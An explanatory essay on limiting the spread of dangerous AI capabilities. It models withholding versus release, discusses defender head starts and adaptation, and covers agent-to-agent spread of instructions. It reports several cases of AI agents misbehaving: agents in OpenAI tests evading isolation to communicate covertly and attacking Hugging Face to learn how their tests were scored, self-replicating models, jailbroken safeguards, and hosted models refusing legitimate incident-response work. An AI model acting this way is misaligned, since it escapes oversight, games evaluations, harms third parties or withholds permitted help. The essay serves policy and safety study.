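Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the developers with the most computing power will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and that they should test for it and warn others. They also expect governments to need defences for when the capability becomes widely available. A warning is only useful if somebody can act on it before attackers get the capability another way, and some attackers will do so sooner than others.

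### Who finds a substitute first?

Criminals may find a substitute for a withheld model sooner than a hospital can, because they can buy stolen accounts or break a licence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this concern mathematically.

Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ, while the restriction lasts. The chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. The rate is λS for sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, and λD for ordinary defenders. If a group has several independent routes, such as theft, resold access and rival models, its overall rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

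To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each one spends with the capability, counting later years for less. With a discount rate of ρ, someone who gets the capability at time T and keeps it has e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of use. Averaged over the possible values of T, this comes to

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

which rises as λ rises. Attackers therefore spend more time with the capability than defenders do whenever λS is greater than λD, whatever the discount rate. In this sense a restriction favours attackers if they find substitutes faster, even though it delays them too.

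In Commey's main example, λS is 0.95 a year, λD is 0.70 and ρ is 0.35. Attackers get 2.09 discounted years with the capability and defenders get 1.90, out of a maximum of 2.86 for anyone who has it from the start. The restriction gives attackers a modest advantage.

Release makes a difference only to people who would not otherwise have had the capability. After one year the share of each group still without it is e^(−λ), so the example gives:

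| Group | Average wait under restriction | Has a substitute within a year | Gain from immediate release, at one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Casual misusers | Very long | Hardly any | Nearly 1 |

The last column is a fraction of what the capability is worth to that group. Casual misusers are people who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but won't go to much trouble for it. They gain the most from release because a restriction keeps nearly all of them out.

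Commey chose these rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. Which group has the higher rate can also change. Suppose the attackers' rate (λS) of 0.95 consists of 0.50 from rival models, 0.30 from distillation and 0.15 from theft. If providers stopped distillation completely, λS would fall to 0.65, below the defenders' 0.70, and the restriction would no longer favour attackers. Closing routes that only attackers use can therefore remove their advantage as well as slow them down.

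The model's weakest assumption is that the two groups find substitutes independently. The most common substitute is likely to be a rival's open-weight model, which reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the model rules out such shared events. When both groups get it at once, the one that uses it sooner has the advantage. A criminal group can begin within hours, but a hospital may need a budget, a contractor and its lawyers' approval. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, which a state agency is much more likely to have than a hospital.

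### A larger gain for defenders is not enough

The table shows a gain of 0.50 for defenders and 0.39 for sophisticated attackers. Commey argues that this difference does not support release, because the gains are not in the same units. The case for release depends on how much protection or harm each group produces with the capability.

Suppose a full unit of the capability prevents $100 million of damage when defenders have it, and causes $100 million of damage when sophisticated attackers have it. Release then prevents about $50 million of damage and causes $39 million, leaving a benefit of about $11 million. Casual misusers gain nearly a full unit, so if they do more than about $11 million of damage in total, release causes net harm. The calculation also doesn't account for the harm of being unable to take the model back.

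Some capabilities are more useful for attack than for defense. In Commey's example, attackers gain more than defenders at one year if the capability is worth at least 28% more to attackers. This could easily be true of a model that helps make pathogens, because defenders need vaccines and hospitals much more than they need advice on growing a virus.

Safeguards on an open-weight model can help here even though experts can remove them. In Commey's model, they do nothing against sophisticated attackers but deter many casual misusers, the group that release helps most. They also hinder some legitimate work. Safeguards deter casual misusers only if they are reasonably hard to get around, and some aren't. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. None of these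 techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI. However, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, also met no refusals when they had GLM-5.3 build attacks on a web browser.

Commey then compared four policies: permanent restriction, early access for defenders followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost no safeguards. With the example's numbers, early access for defenders did slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and both did better than permanent restriction. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44%, early access in 31%, permanent restriction in 18%, and immediate release with almost no safeguards in 7%.

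These percentages depend on the assumptions tested, so they aren't probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, permanent restriction was best in 32% of cases, almost as often as release with safeguards. The effect of casual misuse is more informative. Permanent restriction was best in 2.5% of cases where casual misuse did little harm and in 38% where it did a lot. A capability that an unskilled person could use to cause serious damage is therefore a better candidate for restriction than one that only a spy agency could exploit.

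### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also release a model in stages, which may help defenders. In 2019, OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model for 11 days before publishing the weights. A developer could use such a delay to let selected organisations find and fix weaknesses before the wider release, though neither of these delays was specifically for defenders.

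The head start works only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, so that they take 1/μ years on average, and let τ be the length of the head start in years. Commey finds the chance of success by adding up, for every moment t before τ, the chance that defenders finish then and attackers have not yet found a substitute:

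∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) × e^(−λS·t) dt = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first part of the result is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the second is the chance that either side wins before the public release.

| Average time to deploy protection | Average time for attackers to find a substitute | Length of head start | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 6 months | 60% |
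| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 12 months | 70% |
| 3 months | 12.6 months | 6 months | 74% |
| 2.4 months | 12.6 months | 6 months | 80% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 12 months | 11% |

The top row uses Commey's rates, with μ = 2.5, and the third row uses μ = 4. Doubling the head start from six months to twelve raises the chance from 60% to 70%, but halving the time defenders need raises it to 80%. A developer funding a defender-first release may therefore do more good by paying people to install fixes than by waiting longer. In the bottom row, even an unlimited head start would succeed only one time in nine.

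The formula covers a single typical deployment. It leaves out leaks by recipients, fixes that don't work, and everyone who isn't on the list. A careful programme might protect nearly all its members and still leave most small companies exposed.

### Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic tried this approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues describe the model as the first that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of selling the model to the public. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Because the model was hosted, they had no weights to leak.

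The programme's exclusivity did not last long, because OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5 to customers on 23 April. AISI describes GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview together as some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. Attackers still had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI could close their accounts. In August, Z.AI released GLM-5.3, which had weak safeguards. In one test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). By this measure, defenders had a head start of about four months over anyone with enough hardware to run GLM-5.3.

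If a fix takes 4.8 months on average to reach users, as in Commey's example, about 57% of fixes would arrive within four months. Of 10,000 flaws found on the first day, about 4,300 would still be open to attack when the substitute appeared. The real number could be much higher or lower, because Anthropic's figure counts flaws that defenders found, and a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix.

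Repairing a flaw can even help attackers for a while. Many software projects publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what was wrong. Ament and colleagues tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. They gave the model only what was public when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to work. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers spent over $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including preparation.

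The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw, which nobody had published. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They spent about another $100,000 on attacks against Google's browser, Chrome, and all of those failed, so the experiment doesn't show that every published fix can be exploited. But it suggests that a programme that produces thousands of fixes should plan for how quickly they reach users, since attackers may learn from each one where to look.

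By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert considered this a reason to be sceptical of calls to ban open models. The lack of a known case is some evidence that the danger was less immediate than Anthropic feared. But victims often take months to discover a break-in, and they may never learn which model the attacker ran on a private machine.

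### Using the time

Delay does no good by itself if everyone is just as vulnerable when it ends. The policy researcher Helen Toner bases an alternative to long-term restriction on this point. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. Society can use this period to prepare.

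Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier (the best models at any given time) and those aimed at a fixed level of capability. Frontier development can feasibly be kept to a few developers, because the best models need enormous computing clusters. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed capability, and the cost of reaching it keeps falling. If uranium enrichment became so efficient that people could make a bomb from ordinary soil, inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large garden. Similarly, controls on a fixed level of AI capability would need to become more intrusive each year, even as they became less effective.

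The buffer can end at different times for different attackers. An organisation with expensive hardware can use a large open-weight model as soon as its weights are public. People with only a gaming computer have to wait until a smaller model matches it, which took a year or less when Epoch AI studied this in August 2025. Preparing for the first group is more urgent, though the second group is far larger.

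Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of the most dangerous capabilities, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting those capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner favours both. Earlier forecasting is more attractive because it doesn't restrict anyone's access, and the tests that developers run on unreleased models already provide some warning.

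For cybersecurity, the main task is to find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them more quickly from test versions to the public one. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which may still be too slow against a model that can exploit a flaw in less than two days. Many hospitals and water companies run software that is updated less often, so they also need staff, money and plans for recovering from a successful attack. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and passes them to the organisations at risk. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly the flaws were fixed.

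Preparing defenses against biological attacks depends much less on AI. A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order pieces of DNA from a company that makes them. The company can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the customer got instructions from an open-weight model, a stolen model or a textbook. But a customer whom one company refuses can try a less careful one, so screening works best when every company does it.

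Toner's other examples, presented as sketches by someone who isn't a biosecurity expert, include better monitoring for outbreaks, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses at once. Unlike any restriction on models, these measures also help against natural diseases and laboratory accidents. A government can buy masks within a few months, but a universal flu vaccine could take many years, so a four- or five-month lag in open-weight models can't be expected to give enough time to develop one.

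Preparation for this threat should therefore have begun well before any open-weight model could help someone carry it out. Toner thought developers had already given a clear enough warning, citing the safety document for OpenAI's research tool Deep Research, in which OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

### The case for holding on longer

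Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for much stricter control in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper Toner was answering. They propose tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that could help with catastrophic attacks, and building in safeguards against misuse. Supporters reason that some people certainly want to carry out such attacks, that society can't reliably stop them today, and that one successful attack could kill millions.

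Toner accepts all of that and rejects only the conclusion that governments should restrict access indefinitely, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. If a capability will be cheap to develop in three years whatever anyone does, society needs defences by then on either view. The two sides differ over how far a government should go to turn three years into five, and how much privacy and freedom it should give up to do so.

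The speed of AI progress is the hardest problem for Toner's approach, as Toner admits. If several dangerous capabilities arrive within a year or two, governments may not be able to prepare properly for any of them. Events in 2026 give this worry some support. A buffer of a few months was long enough to find thousands of software flaws, but probably too short to change how hospitals and power companies protect themselves. Someone who thinks adaptation will usually fail has a good reason to want more delay, even if the delay has serious drawbacks.

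The risk of rare but catastrophic misuse strengthens the case for delay, especially in biology, where defenders have no equivalent of a software update. A government could reasonably push for a long delay on models that give detailed help with pathogens and accept a much shorter delay on hacking tools that defenders also need.

Many people who call for nonproliferation seem to want something similar. Toner found that, when pressed, they often meant delaying open releases by a year or two and giving defenders time to prepare. Some were really more worried about people losing control of AI, a danger that Toner's argument doesn't cover.

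### The case for openness

Mozilla gives examples of people whose needs a hosted model would not meet. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These are good arguments for open models in general, but weaker ones for publishing the most capable hacking model of the year. A rule that covered only the few most dangerous models would not affect the farmers. It could affect them later if its capability threshold stayed fixed and small models reached it.

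A stronger argument is that restriction moves some risks instead of removing them. Commey cites work by Gomes on this displaced risk and lists dangers of relying on a few providers: surveillance, unfair refusals, censorship, sudden withdrawal, political capture and a break-in that affects every customer at once. The suspension of Fable 5 in June was a sudden withdrawal. A hospital that depends on one hosted model for its security could lose that protection overnight because of an unrelated dispute.

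Hosted models that are still available can also refuse to help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems in July, it had to analyze over 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried commercial hosted models, but they refused because the requests contained real attack commands, which their safeguards treated as an attempt to cause harm. The company then turned to GLM 5.2. An attacker in the same position would have had no reason to try the hosted models first.

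This is a single incident, and nobody knows how often hosted models refuse such work. Opening every powerful model to everyone would be a drastic solution. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a tested model of one's own ready for requests the hosted models reject. Commey adds that this model needn't be public. A developer could supply one privately to emergency responders, or give identified responders a mode that has fewer refusals and keeps a permanent record of what they do with it.

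Developers can't judge this neutrally. A company that sells access earns money from a restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company that publishes weights may gain customers for its other products, or damage a rival's business, while strangers are harmed by any misuse. Commey therefore suggests that whoever decides on a release should name the groups it affects, estimate how soon each could find a substitute, and say what protections will be in place and when. Outsiders could then check those estimates against what happened.

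## Do AI agents make the spread more like an infection?

The comparison with disease works badly for published weights, largely because people download them from a public page instead of getting them from one another. AI agents might make the comparison fit better, because they can affect one another directly. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. Agents increasingly read emails, code and reports written by other agents, and what an agent reads can change what it does. If what it then writes changes how other agents act, an instruction or a technique can spread from agent to agent without any person deciding to pass it on.

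Agents can also recover, because many forget what they have read when a session ends unless they saved it to a file. An outbreak among them therefore resembles the SIS model and has a threshold. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough formula for this threshold. If an agent passes an idea on in a fraction p of its meetings, the idea tends to multiply once each agent meets more than 1/p others. At p = 0.5 that means more than two others, and at p = 0.05 more than twenty.

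### Twelve days on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network, organised like Reddit, where every account belongs to an AI agent. People set up the agents and give them private instructions but do not post themselves. For *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the site's first 12 days, starting on 28 January 2026. They searched the posts for words connected with 47 capabilities, which they classed as benign (such as programming in Python), dual-use (such as trading) or risky (such as exploiting software flaws).

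They reported a reproduction number, R0, of 3.53 for dual-use capabilities, 2.33 for benign ones and 1.26 for risky ones, and concluded that the spread is hard to suppress. If they are right, a platform for agents could do little to contain a dangerous technique once agents start discussing it.

Zerhoudi and colleagues counted mentions, so at most they measured the spread of awareness. An agent that writes about an exploit may be unable to carry one out, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from posts whether it can.

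They also checked whether the mentions had spread at all, since agents with similar instructions might bring up the same subjects independently. They shuffled the timestamps of the mentions 1,000 times and compared the results with the real order. Dual-use and benign mentions clustered in time more than chance would explain. For risky mentions, the p-value was 0.993, meaning that nearly all the shuffled versions were at least as clustered as the real one. The timing therefore gives no sign that agents picked up risky subjects from one another. The dual-use result is ambiguous, because outside news could have prompted many agents to post about trading on the same day.

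### An estimate that cannot fall below one

Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated R0 from the formula

R0 = 1/(1 − f)

where f is the share of agents that had mentioned a capability by the end of the 12 days, out of the 18,350 that had mentioned at least one. In the SIS model, this formula holds when f is the share infected at a single moment, after new infections and recoveries have come into balance. An agent that mentioned Python once on the first day and never again would have recovered by then, but the study still counts it.

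The formula also gives a value above 1 whenever f is above zero, as the researchers say. For example, 1,586 of the 18,350 agents (8.6%) mentioned prompt injection, a way of getting an agent to ignore its instructions, so R0 comes out at 1.09. The researchers interpret this as communities taking up the subject faster than they drop it. But the formula would give the same value if all 1,586 agents had got the subject from their owners and none had read another agent's post.

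The choice of denominator matters too. Dividing by all 46,872 agents lowers the range of R0 from 1.26–3.53 to 1.09–1.39.

The claim about suppression depends on R0 being proportional to the rate of transmission, as Zerhoudi and colleagues state. Cutting transmission by a fraction X should then multiply R0 by (1 − X). By this rule, a 21% cut would bring R0 for the risky category below 1. Benign capabilities would need a 57% cut and dual-use ones 72%.

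Their published results don't follow the rule. For dual-use capabilities after a 30% cut, they report 2.01, but the rule gives 2.47. They seem to have reduced f by 30% instead, from 0.717 to 0.502, and put that value back into the first formula.

| Capabilities | Reported R0 | After a 30% cut, by the stated rule | After a 30% cut in f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dual-use | 3.53 | 2.47 | 2.01 |
| Benign | 2.33 | 1.63 | 1.67 |
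| Risky | 1.26 | 0.88 | 1.17 |

In this calculation, R0 stays above 1 unless f falls to zero, so no intervention could have succeeded. The strongest one modelled, a 70% cut in transmission with faster recovery, leaves R0 values of 1.12, 1.09 and 1.03. The first formula gives the same values if f falls to 15% of its original value.

Applying the stated rule correctly wouldn't show that suppression is easy, because the starting values of R0 are unreliable. The study is a useful record of what agents wrote about, but it is not evidence that the spread of capabilities among them is hard to suppress.

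### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

Experiments can trace who influenced whom. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave one agent an idea and an urge to spread it, then watched whether other agents took it up. The ideas ranged from concern for whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. In teams of six agents working on a programming project, harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash took up the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Ideas also spread much less when the first agent could reach the team only through one intermediary.

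The researchers then tested longer chains, in which agents met briefly in pairs and lost their memory of the conversation afterwards. Some instructions, including harmful ones, kept spreading at a steady rate from one meeting to the next. Other messages kept spreading but changed. For example, one about American dominance turned into one about the Linux system the agents ran on. Viruses can also mutate, but an attacker who wants agents to do something specific gains little if the message no longer serves its original purpose.

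These ideas spread much less easily on social media. On a simulated copy of Moltbook, the same methods failed to produce a message that kept spreading, partly because agents trusted posts less than direct messages and partly because unrelated posts weakened the effect. The researchers found several attempts to spread such messages on the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any was very successful.

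Harmful instructions may spread better through shared documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulations of personal assistants that never communicate directly. Their users exchange ordinary files, and each user asks their own assistant to read and write them. The researchers put a harmful instruction in one file. In groups of 3 to 12 assistants, the instruction reached an average of 38% of those running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

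In larger groups of 30, each assistant infected early on passed the instruction to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. These reproduction numbers come from traced transmissions, unlike the Moltbook ones. Just over half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their group. This pattern makes targeting hubs attractive in the theory.

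Unlike a cold, an instruction can also spread through files that assistants write and read. In one simulation, a file was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it, and it accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could have caught the instruction again from the same file.

The simulations are probably close to a worst case for now, because every assistant in a group ran the same model. The researchers also adapted the instruction to that model in advance, which took 4,002 trial runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. A real office with several kinds of assistant would be harder to infect, but an attacker who found that one common model was vulnerable could reach everyone who used it.

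In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied why an agent that rarely misbehaves by itself might join in another agent's misbehavior. They gave four models 20 tasks in which harm was possible. The models did something harmful in 0 to 5% of ordinary runs, but in 40 to 95% of runs where they took over another agent's unsafe work partway through. They did harm more often after these handovers than when someone directly asked them to. The experiment tested only one handover, so it doesn't show harmful behavior passing along a chain of agents, but a population of agents could evidently be safe most of the time and still be very susceptible to a single bad example.

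In most of these experiments, the message changed what the agents did with abilities they already had. A dangerous capability can spread this way only if the message contains a technique that its readers couldn't have worked out themselves, or at least not as quickly.

### One agent's discovery

This happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models' ability to hack. The company meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how one agent found a flaw early on 11 July that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. Another agent reproduced the attack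 and posted its version on the message board. Hundreds of agents then dropped other work to use it. Of the 533 agents active on the board in that period, over 90% joined in.

Most of these agents received the technique as text, so they did not have to find the flaw themselves. They already had the skill and the computers to apply it, so having a copy was almost the same as having effective access. The same technique would have spread more slowly among people, since each person would have had to notice it, understand it and decide to spend time on it.

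The agents may not have infected one another, even though the rush looks like an epidemic. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models the incident mathematically and compares the model with the records. About a dozen agents made the important discoveries, around a hundred reproduced and packaged them, and roughly 700 used the results. In the account that fits best, each agent had its own threshold for deciding that an attack was worthwhile, and each public discovery took many agents past their thresholds at once, regardless of how many had already joined.

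In the Bass equation, such a board, like a public download page, would count mostly towards p, the part of the spread that isn't contagious. Graber notes that the published records don't rule out a role for direct contact between agents, because some agents gave work to others. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks that traced back to a single coordinator.

If this account is right, the board was a better target than any of the agents that used it. OpenAI had accidentally cleared an earlier board when it rebuilt the software the agents were using to communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates both the rebuilding and the appearance of a new board to 8 July. Deleting the agents' messages had not stopped them from communicating, because they could still reach the same shared software.

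The incident also shows that storing files for so many people makes a hub attractive to attackers as well as users. The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for records that would reveal how OpenAI was scoring their tests. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and the passwords or keys to several systems. Someone with that kind of access might be able to replace a popular model with an altered one, which downloaders would then pass on in good faith. A government that relies on a few platforms to contain dangerous models therefore has to care how secure those platforms are.

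### Models that copy themselves

An agent could also spread a whole model by breaking into another computer and installing the weights there. Until recently this was mostly a theoretical concern. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Air, Volkov and colleagues, reported that Claude Opus 4, released a year earlier, succeeded in 6% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in 81%. The Claude models installed copies of Qwen, an open-weight model, because they had no access to their own weights. A small version of Qwen installed its own weights in 33% of attempts.

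The copies could make further copies. In one test, a model started on a computer in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction. But the researchers had given each target an easy flaw and no defences. Success rates also fell with each successive copy. For a larger version of Qwen, they were 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. At 6%, a copy would have to try about 17 such machines to produce one more copy on average, which is a reproduction number of 1.

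A program can keep trying to break into machines, even 17 of them, without tiring. In the experiments in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), individual attacks often failed, but the worm's copies kept returning to difficult targets until one got in. The worm also had no central machine whose removal would have stopped the other copies.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes newer results that Anthropic published in October. The company placed a self-copying agent on one of eight simulated devices. Using GLM-5.2, the agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. In a separate test, Anthropic split a version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and the model ran, though slowly. The company estimated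 that a small model could match GLM-5.2 at the self-copying task by the end of 2026.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the test was set up to succeed, because the researchers told the agents to spread and left the target machines without passwords. This is a fair criticism of the result as a forecast, though many cheap household devices are badly protected. The size of the models is another obstacle, since experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would probably attract attention. A small model on home devices would be harder to notice.

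Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one device would become about a million in 60 days. Cleaning about a fifth of the infected devices each day would cancel that growth, provided they weren't reinfected. The owner of an infected television box doesn't want to keep the copy, so self-copying models bring back an epidemic threshold that ordinary downloads lack.

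*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that copied weights are identical to the originals, so copying alone can't make them evolve as it does a virus. But agents can pass on notes as well as weights. In Anthropic's tests, small models that left notes for later copies raised their success at the setup task from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% later. A defence that worked against the first copies might therefore work less well against later ones.

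Self-copying does little to widen access to open-weight models, since anyone can download one with much less trouble. In some of the tests by Air and colleagues, the agent fetched the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on. But self-copying can make a model harder to control, because there may be no customer account to close and no willing host to ask for a takedown.

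### Which measures have evidence behind them?

Isolation has the most direct support. Wu and colleagues found that two test environments meant to be separate could exchange information when set up with a common tool's default settings. Removing the receiving environment's network connection stopped the exchange, and that environment could still do its local work. The test was small, covered only one route and involved no AI agents, but it shows that operators shouldn't assume separate tasks run on separate networks.

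After the July incident, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for risky work and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It could quarantine them because the model was for internal use only, whereas nobody could quarantine GLM-5.2 in the same way.

Limits on links between agents also have some experimental support, since the extra intermediary greatly reduced spread in the programming teams. The simulations of shared files also suggest that fewer contacts should mean fewer infections. An assistant that read an infected file adopted the instruction 69 to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but most had few chances to read one, and the number infected grew steadily instead of exponentially. The drawback is that these limits also restrict useful collaboration, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which defences against spread made collaboration worse.

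A more selective approach is to check what agents save and share. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that an ordinary classifier, which checked whether an instruction came from someone other than the user, caught every infected memory from the main attack but also wrongly flagged four of 24 harmless ones. The researchers suggest checking the most widely read files first, which is targeted immunisation applied to documents. This is sensible because the spread in their simulations was unequal, but they inferred the benefit from that pattern and did not rerun the simulations with the checks in place.

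Skill files, which give agents instructions for particular tasks, may be harder to check this way. Harmless skill files also consist of instructions from someone other than the user, so a classifier that looks for such instructions could flag nearly every skill file. A useful check would have to depend on what the instructions do, or at least on who wrote them.

The easiest measure is to warn the agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' standing instructions, and it made them almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would get past it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the idea, so the protection spread too. An operator can give the same warning to every agent it runs without first working out which ones are hubs. The warning wouldn't stop an attacker's own agents, so self-copying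 models still have to be stopped at the machines they try to enter.
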